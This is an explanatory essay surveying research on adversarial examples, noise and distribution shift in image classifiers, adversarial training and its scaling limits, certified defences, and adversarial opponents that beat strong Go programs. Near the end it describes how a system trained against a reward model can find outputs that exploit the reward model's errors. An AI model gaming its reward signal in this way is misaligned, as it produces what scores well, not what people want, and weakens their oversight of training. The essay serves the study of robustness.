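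With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, a typical input is 0.05 from the boundary, give or take 0.01. An attack of length 0.08 works on more than 99% of inputs. A random change of length 0.5 typically moves an input only 0.005 towards or away from the boundary, so changing a typical input's label would take a movement of about ten standard deviations.

For their experiments, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked each image along a single gradient direction and recorded the shortest change that worked. They then tried 2,000 random changes per image, at several multiples of that length. For the middle-ranked pair among those they summarise, the attack worked on 90% of correctly classified test images. Of the images that the attack could fool, this is the share that at least one of the 2,000 random changes also fooled:

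| Length of random change ÷ length of attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 13% |
| 10 | 41% | 57% |

The attack worked on 94% of images for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, while random changes ten times as large caused errors on only 2.5% of the images where the attack had worked.

### Two results about the same boundary

The two papers describe the same geometry. For an input at distance ε from a flat boundary, Sutton and colleagues prove that a random change of length up to δ crosses it with probability at most

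½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

This falls exponentially with n only if δ stays fixed, which means that the noise in each pixel gets weaker as the number of pixels grows. Ford and colleagues instead fix the noise per pixel, so the length grows as σ√n. Putting δ = σ√n into the bound gives approximately

½ · e^(−ε²/(2σ²)),

which no longer depends on n. For ε = 0.23 and σ = 0.1 it is about 3%, consistent with the exact figure of 1%.

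On CIFAR-10, a flat boundary would produce 1% errors only when the noise is about 24 times as long as the attack. Sutton and colleagues tested noise up to 10 times as long. At that length, the formula predicts that trying 2,000 random changes on each image would fool a network on about 3 images in 100,000. The observed share was 41%, so the networks were much less stable under noise than they would be with a flat boundary at the attack's distance. A likely reason is that one gradient direction rarely leads to the nearest error. If the boundary were at about 60% of the attack's length, the formula would give roughly the observed share.

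Random noise fails to reveal a nearby boundary only when there is a gap between it and the inputs. A second model has no such gap. Each class fills half of an n-dimensional ball, and the boundary is where the two flat faces touch. Most inputs are then only about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random change of fixed length also moves them toward or away from it by about 1/√n. A random change of length 0.5 therefore flips about 15% of labels, however many dimensions there are.

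The papers still disagree about what noise is good for. Ford and colleagues recommend it as a test of defences, because several defences that attackers had already broken did not help against Gaussian noise either. Sutton and colleagues consider noise an inefficient way to find or remove adversarial examples. Both can be right, since engineers can learn from noise only when it is strong enough to cause errors.

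Their results on training with noise differ more. When Ford and colleagues trained networks on Gaussian noise, the errors were farther away on average. Sutton and colleagues added random values of up to ±0.5 to every pixel during training. Across the nine pairs of classes they report, average test accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.6%. The average successful attack became longer for five pairs and shorter for four.

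### New photographs of the same things

Natural shift is harder to study, because nobody can write down the distribution that a new source of photographs follows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made the shift as small as they could by collecting new test sets with the procedures that had produced the old ones. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

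Every network did worse on the new test sets. In 2019 the best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate, and the best ImageNet network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random variation in samples of this size could explain only one or two points. The ranking of the networks stayed almost the same, and on CIFAR-10 an extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new one. This is evidence against the idea that developers had tuned their networks to the old test sets over the years, because then the newest networks should have lost the most and the ranking should have changed.

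Recht and colleagues conclude that the new test images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the networks nearly matched their accuracies on the original ImageNet test set. People would struggle to say how the two test sets differ, so a shift too subtle to notice can cause many errors even without an attacker.

### Accuracy inside and outside the training distribution

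Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested in *Accuracy on the Line* whether this pattern holds for other shifts. They plotted accuracy on the training distribution against accuracy on a shifted one, after converting each accuracy p to Φ⁻¹(p). For 1,060 models tested on another re-collected CIFAR-10 set, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods fell on the same lines as deep networks. Longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

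They explain the line with two Gaussian classes that have means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The shift multiplies the means by α, multiplies the standard deviation by γ, and adds a vector of length β in a random direction Δ to μ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracies

before: Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

after: Φ( (α·θ·μ + β·θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖) ).

In high dimensions, a random Δ is almost perpendicular to θ, so the term with β nearly vanishes. This leaves a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier.

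Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 1 and the classifier's average margin is two standard deviations, which makes it 97.7% accurate. Reducing α from 1 to 0.7 weakens the difference between the classes and lowers accuracy to 91.9%. With α at 1, adding a random vector with β = 3 typically changes accuracy by about 0.2 points. If an attacker who knows θ chooses Δ with the same β, accuracy falls to 16%.

Miller and colleagues point out that such an attacker can destroy the linear relation. In this model, natural shift makes images harder for every classifier, while an attack targets one classifier's weak direction. Both move inputs across the same boundary, but a network's accuracy under natural shift does little to predict its accuracy against the attacker.

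Gaussian noise is one of the exceptions to the line. On CIFAR-10 images with equal noise in every direction, the line accounted for 44% of the variation. With noise that varied in the same directions as the images themselves, it accounted for 93%. Equal noise has the most effect in directions where the images hardly vary, and networks with the same accuracy can differ a lot in how much they rely on those directions.

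Under some natural shifts, too, accuracy on the training distribution does not reliably predict accuracy outside it. Among models that were about 95% accurate at recognising tumours in tissue images, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports a more extreme case, in which models that do better on the training distribution do worse outside it.

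### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. For example, the tint of the stain might match the diagnosis on 95% of a hospital's slides. A network that relies on the tint and one that relies on the cells could then both be 95% accurate at that hospital. At a hospital where the tint is unrelated to the diagnosis, the network that relies on tint would drop to 50%, while the other could stay at 95%.

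Those are the two ends of the range Miller and colleagues found. The hospitals differed in how they stained and photographed tissue, though the study did not show that tint was the cause. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread, as expected if shortcuts contribute.

They also tested how much of the accuracy drop comes from cues specific to one training set. Networks trained on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet includes the same classes. These networks lost less accuracy on the re-collected CIFAR-10 set than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, but still lost some. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from what networks learn from one collection, and part from harder pictures.

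Shortcuts can fail for a different reason from the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues studied. A slide's tint may predict the label at only some hospitals, but changing the tint of the whole slide can be a far larger change than attackers are usually allowed to make. A faint pixel pattern can be easy for an attacker to reverse and still predict the label at every hospital. Stopping a network from using one of these cues wouldn't stop it from using the other.

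More varied training data should help against shortcuts, because a false cue is less likely to hold across many sources. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites evidence that CLIP resists natural shift mainly because its training data is diverse. That diversity did not make CLIP resistant to attacks, so developers still train it separately against them.

### Which gains carry over

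If attacks, noise and natural shift expose one weakness, training a network on noise, attacks or more varied photographs to reduce one kind of error should also reduce the others. If the causes are separate, that training could leave another kind of error unchanged or make it worse. A correlation between the three kinds of error across many networks is weaker evidence for a single cause than a method that reduces all three, because better networks may improve at everything for unrelated reasons.

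Ford and colleagues looked for such gains on a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Training an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on images with that noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, and its average accuracy over the corruptions they could run from 45.0% to 52.6%. But its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on foggy images and from 45.2% to 39.0% on images with altered contrast. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also helped with noise and especially with blur, but reduced accuracy at the most severe contrast change to 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

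Even the gain against noise was easily lost. The noise-trained ImageNet network correctly classified 57% of images at the strongest Gaussian noise, but only 10% in the benchmark's published files, which JPEG compression had altered in ways that are hard to see.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains why noise and attacks go together. Moving the boundary further away in L2 distance provably increases resistance to random noise, but the norms used for attacks don't match most natural changes. The earlier two-direction example shows how one training method can have opposite effects. Adversarial training makes the classifier there rely less on the second direction, in which the classes differ only slightly:

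| Test inputs | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92% | 86% |
| Noise with variance 0.1 added in both directions | 72% | 84% |
| Class difference in the first direction cut by 80% | 80% | 61% |

Noise hides the small difference, so the classifier that relies on it loses more accuracy. A shift that weakens the large difference hurts the other classifier more. Fog and low contrast may be shifts of this kind, since they remove much of the broad variation in light and dark.

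### Robustness on shifted images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured whether robust accuracy itself survives a shift. They attacked 706 robust models on both ordinary and shifted test images. The shifts were the same 15 corruptions and four other image collections for each training set. For CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, four of the results were:

| Model | Clean accuracy: ordinary images / shifted images | Robust accuracy: ordinary images / shifted images |
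|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, designed for corruptions | 96.5% / 83.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% |
| PLAT, designed for corruptions | 94.7% / 80.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training | 83.4% / 64.6% | 49.4% / 30.2% |
| Most robust model on ordinary images | 93.2% / 76.0% | 70.7% / 44.4% |

The models keep some of their robustness. On average, the CIFAR-10 models lose 18 percentage points and the ImageNet models lose 27. Li and colleagues stress that the most robust models lose the most points. However, the most robust CIFAR-10 model keeps 63% of its original robustness, while one of the least robust, which falls from 43.3% to 25.3%, keeps only 58%.

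For most shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images also rises almost linearly with robust accuracy on ordinary ones. On foggy images, the gain is only about one point for every ten points gained on ordinary ImageNet images. If the overall trend continued, a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images would reach only about 43% on shifted ones. The trend may not hold that far, because such a model would be far more robust than any in the study.

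In the first two rows, the models best at handling corruptions have almost no robustness to attacks. This could be only because attacks are a harder test, so it doesn't prove that they are a separate problem. If a flat decision boundary were an L2 distance of 0.5 from each image, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 would cause an error about once in 3.5 million images. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times that distance. A network could therefore be almost perfect in noise and still fail under nearly every attack, even if the same boundary caused both kinds of error. The losses in fog and contrast are better evidence for separate causes, because the same training improved one kind of robustness and reduced another.

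Even different attacks don't all expose the same weakness. In Li and colleagues' results, robustness to attacks under one norm predicts robustness under another norm or a larger budget fairly well, but for CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, it barely predicts robustness to small geometric distortions. A network trained against such distortions kept only 0.1% accuracy under L-infinity attacks.

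Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) report a more optimistic result in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained on images from several domains and found that robustness carried over to a domain the network had never seen. The visual similarity of the domains was a poor predictor of how much carried over. OODRobustBench found large losses in models trained on a single source, so the two results are compatible, and training on several sources may be part of the remedy.

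### Vision-language models

Most recent vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, use CLIP's image encoder or a variant of it, so developers usually defend them by adversarially training that encoder further. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes one such method, FARE, whose gains carried over from classification to captioning and question answering. The paper also says that existing methods tend to overfit to particular datasets or miss some of the relationships between images and text.

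Robustness that carries over to a new task may not carry over to a new kind of input. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures overlaid with misleading words, unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers often misclassify them, and misleading images constructed from language. SigLIP2, another family of image-and-text models, did best overall. Versions of CLIP made robust to attacks could be more vulnerable to these inputs than ordinary CLIP.

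We would expect this pattern if the failures had several causes. Small attacks and Gaussian noise seem to expose largely the same nearby boundary, and defences that move it away from the inputs usually help with both. But a model can still depend on the wrong cue after its boundary has moved, and it may depend on that cue more if adversarial training removes some of the others.

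## Do more data, larger models and adversarial training remove the fragility?

Image classifiers make far fewer mistakes than they did in 2013, but the explanations for adversarial examples lead to different predictions about whether these should be fading too. If the cause is unconstrained directions or fragile but useful features, more photographs of the same kind shouldn't help. Adversarial training should help in both cases, although giving up useful features would lower accuracy on unaltered images. If the cause is amplification, extra layers could do harm unless training limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input. Wider networks could be more robust if the cause is superposition.

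The geometric argument is the most pessimistic, because it implies that the nearest error moves farther away only when errors become extremely rare. There is more reason for hope if stable solutions exist but training misses them, since more examples and parameters should then help, provided the training method also optimizes for robustness.

### The record on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 has the longest history of results. Nicholas Carlini's page *Initial Query* reproduces part of the RobustBench leaderboard for 2019 to 2022. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set a later record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and the best network that *VanillaBench* lists in July 2026 comes from Amini and colleagues. All robust accuracies below are measured against AutoAttack. The 2019 and 2022 networks are examples and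 may not be the best of their years.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, trained on the 50,000 original images | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019, with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2022, with 10 million synthetic images | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| 2024, with 500 million images, mostly synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Best listed in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Robust accuracy has risen by 31 points since 2017, and clean accuracy has risen too. The best robust network is wrong on 6.4% of clean images and the best ordinary network on 0.5%, yet the robust network's errors are further from most images. As on MNIST, this counts against the geometric argument as the main cause. Ordinary networks have hardly become more robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduces nearly all image models without robust training to below 10% accuracy.

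The table doesn't isolate the effect of data, because developers also changed the networks and the loss functions. But robust overfitting is a good reason to think data matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how robust accuracy on test images peaks early and then falls as training continues. In its example, a ResNet-18 peaked soon after epoch 100. A network that sees most images only once has much less opportunity to overfit this way.

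Synthetic images can replace real ones surprisingly well. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained entirely on synthetic images reached 71.7% robust accuracy. Image generators learn from real photographs, so their images probably add little new information about what a cat looks like. They may help mainly by giving the attack new images to alter during training.

Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* found that the clean accuracy of 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary network. The gap was 7.6 points when they were compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, so over a third of the larger gap comes from the choice of design. Robust accuracy is also lower on harder datasets, averaging 32.1% on CIFAR-100 with the same perturbation budget as CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on ImageNet with half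 that budget.

Adversarial training also takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. An ordinary step takes three units, one for a forward pass through the network and about two for the backward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten PGD steps, which take 20 units because each needs a forward pass and a gradient for the image alone. The attack also needs the network's output on the clean image, which takes one more forward pass. Their loss, TRADES, penalises both errors on clean images and changes in the output under attack. Computing it and its gradient takes another six units, bringing the total to 27.

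### What a scaling law predicts

To estimate how far larger networks and more data could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and L is the TRADES loss on test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that remains even if both are infinite. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which the researchers measured by how much the images differ statistically from real ones.

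Training a network with N weights on D images takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must train on fewer images. The fit suggests increasing both at nearly the same rate. With a hundred times the computation, the best network would have about 9 times as many weights and train on about 11 times as many images.

The previous record-holders had used networks that were too large for their data. One of these networks had 267 million weights and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Network size was therefore not limiting robustness on CIFAR-10 at that point.

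But robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90% as computation grows, even with perfect synthetic images. The estimated E in that case is 0.48, and a run of 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times more than the record network needed, would lower the loss only to about 0.53. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

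That figure extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude from one network design and one training method. It is good evidence that scaling up the same method would take an impractical amount of compute, but weak evidence about what a better method could do. Amini and colleagues have since gained another 1.6 points with a network of the same depth and width as the 2024 record-holder. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets, so few other groups could try scaling up this way.

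### How people do on the same images

Some of the remaining errors may be due to the images rather than the network. Three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the team's best network, and got about 64% right on average. If they classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the limit the scaling law predicts.

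The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attacked picture no longer clearly showed the object in its label. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. A budget of 8/255 was supposed to be too small to change the correct label, which seems about right for attacks on ordinary networks, where the perturbations look like faint noise. Against a robust network, the attack has to change visible shapes, and in a 32×32 picture it can sometimes turn one animal into another. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

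I would not read much into the match between the two 90% figures. Three people from the research team are a tiny sample. They also made mistakes on the clean versions of the same images, though they scored about 25 points better, so perhaps a third of their errors had nothing to do with the attack. The attack also targeted the network, not the people. Someone who could compute gradients through a human brain might find much more damaging changes, so 90% isn't a measure of human robust accuracy.

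Other experiments show that adversarial perturbations can affect people too. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that perturbations designed to fool ordinary networks reduced people's accuracy when they saw the images briefly, but generally not when they had enough time. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that subtle perturbations can slightly bias people's choices towards the class the attacker chose. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got much stronger effects with perturbations designed to fool adversarially trained networks.

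It still takes much larger changes to affect people than to fool networks. Gaziv and colleagues affected how people saw ImageNet photographs with changes of up to 30 in L2 distance. Two different photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. Shamir and colleagues fooled ordinary ImageNet networks with changes of only about 0.15, 200 times less. People and networks are both unusually sensitive to changes in certain directions, but only networks fail when the changes are practically invisible.

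### Why so many defences failed

A defence can look successful because its developer tested it with an attack that happens not to work on it. Croce and Hein found many such cases, often because the network's gradients had become too small for PGD to follow. Training can also cause this problem directly.

The faster, single-step adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues finds the worst change to an input only if the loss rises almost linearly. The network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending the loss surface so that a single step reaches a harmless input while worse ones remain nearby.

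*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how suddenly single-step adversarial training can fail. Networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but 0.0% at 8/255. At 8/255 they still classified 84.9% of clean images correctly, more than any of the three alternative methods tested. A developer who checked only clean accuracy and single-step attacks could easily have chosen the worst network. The paper's improved method avoids the collapse, but its accuracy drops from 51.3% under a 50-step PGD attack to 42.4% under AutoAttack.

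*Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that even TRADES, an established method, hides useful gradients under some settings. More generally, Trusov and colleagues write that if a defence works well only against specific attacks, other attacks can easily break it. The attacker has the advantage of choosing an attack after the developer has chosen a defence.

*Beyond Accuracy* reports criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

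### What a certified guarantee adds

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, whichever attack someone uses. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing one of the main methods, randomised smoothing. The classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, it stays the most common for every change with an L2 length below

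σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to a flat boundary, but here it is a guarantee. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance r. Among all regions that contain a share p of the noisy copies, the share falls most when the region has a flat edge and the shift moves the image straight toward it. Even then it falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half when r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

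With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed L2 distance is 0.58. On CIFAR-10, this rules out every L-infinity attack of up to about 2.7/255, because such an attack can't have an L2 length above that. For a 224×224 photograph, the limit is only 0.4/255. Guaranteeing the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require noise with σ of about 0.75, three-quarters of the range from black to white, and the classifier would have to recognise the object despite that noise 99% of the time.

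The guarantee therefore lowers clean accuracy, and it also takes more computation because the classifier has to run on many noisy copies of each image. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of DensePure, a leading certified method in 2022. DensePure had 84% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model. Its certified accuracy was 77.8% at an L2 distance of 0.5 and 54.6% at 1.5. (The essay writes these distances as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, apparently by mistake.) A change of length 1.5, spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph, moves each value by only about one step out of 255.

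A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was designed for. It gives no protection against an attacker who rotates the picture, puts a sticker on the object or chooses an unusual photograph.

### Strong Go programs that lose to strange play

Image classifiers may be easy to fool because they are not good enough yet, and a program that outperforms people might be harder to fool. Go is an unusually good test of this idea. Programs such as KataGo learn by playing against themselves, so they train against an opponent that plays to win. They also search ahead before they move, which can correct a mistaken first evaluation.

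Wang and colleagues (2022), whose work FAR.AI's essay describes, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack could still work when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions, far more than it needs for superhuman play. The same strategy worked against two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Separately, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind exploited an in-house copy of AlphaZero.

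The opponent wins these games with legal moves, not with imperceptible changes like those in adversarial images. The moves lead to positions the program handles badly, probably because it seldom meets them when playing itself. Self-play is a form of adversarial training, but the only adversary is a player with the same habits and blind spots. These losses are closer to the failures of learned controllers, except that an opponent leads the program into the situations it handles badly.

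The essay also mentions that KataGo struggles with positions that require careful counting, so the defeats may come from one gap in its skill, which makes them weaker evidence about other kinds of system. But they show that a program can be far better than people on average and still lose almost every game to an opponent that has found such a gap.

### Whether capability brings robustness

FAR.AI's essay argues from cases like this that robustness may keep lagging behind ability. Its subjective guesses, made in 2023, are a 20% chance that the problem is solved before transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly), a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it is never solved. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. The essay also acknowledges evidence on the other side, such as that pre-training on large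 datasets makes image classifiers more robust.

How much scale helps seems to depend on the test. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested vision models against random changes, masks, corruptions and changes of style. On average, ten times more data reduced the success rate of these attacks by about 3.2%, and a network ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections. Unlike these tests, AutoAttack uses the network's gradients to search for the worst small change, and ordinary networks still fail under it almost completely.

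Evidence on language models is similar but more limited. Ziegler and colleagues (2022), cited in the essay, found that a language model was still exploitable after considerable adversarial training. Adversarial training is also harder to afford for large models. If it multiplied the compute required by nine, as it does for Bartoldson's image networks, few developers could use it throughout a large model's training.

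In a small comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues showed GPT-4, a general model that accepts images, the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their network. It classified 44% correctly, compared with about 64% for people. The 44% isn't GPT-4's robust accuracy, because the attack hadn't targeted GPT-4. But its much broader abilities did not bring it up to human performance on these pictures.

In its essay, FAR.AI worries most about systems that help train other systems. A common method trains a network, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people would approve of, then trains a second system to produce outputs that score highly on it. This second round of training searches for high-scoring outputs, and it may find ones that exploit the reward model's errors instead of ones people would want.

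Critics reply that a reward model needn't be robust everywhere. If people keep judging the outputs of the system trained with it, they can correct errors as they appear, and poor robustness just means they need to give more feedback. DAgger corrects learned controllers in much the same way. This should work when errors are visible and corrections generalise. But if every correction leaves many similar errors in place, the amount of feedback could become impractical, and experience with adversarial training on images is not very reassuring.

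### Whether networks learn the concepts people have

Some people who write about AI alignment, though not all, think adversarial examples show that a network has learned a strange set of images that includes most photographs of cats, rather than the concept of a cat. If so, adversarial training would correct the parts of that set near the training images and leave the rest unchanged. Adversarial training also requires someone to specify which changes an attacker can make and what the right answers are. That is easy for small changes to photographs, but much harder for a system that judges whether a plan is good.

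The opposing view is that adversarial training brings the network's concepts closer to ours. Attacks on robust networks often produce meaningful changes, and the results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that some of these also change how people classify the images. If fragile features and high-dimensional geometry explain most adversarial examples, better training and more computation might eventually remove most of the fragility. A third position is that some categories have no simple boundary to learn. For example, a tiny change to a business plan might decide whether the company succeeds, in which case no classifier could predict success both accurately and robustly.

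The evidence from images supports only a partial convergence between networks and human vision. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found that those with more human-like vision were only slightly more robust overall. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks confidently assign a class to a far more varied set of images than photographs of that class would suggest. Of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled Bartoldson's best network, 1,902 were still valid pictures of the original object, so on 19% of the test set a change of at most 8/255 made the network misclassify an object that people could usually still see.
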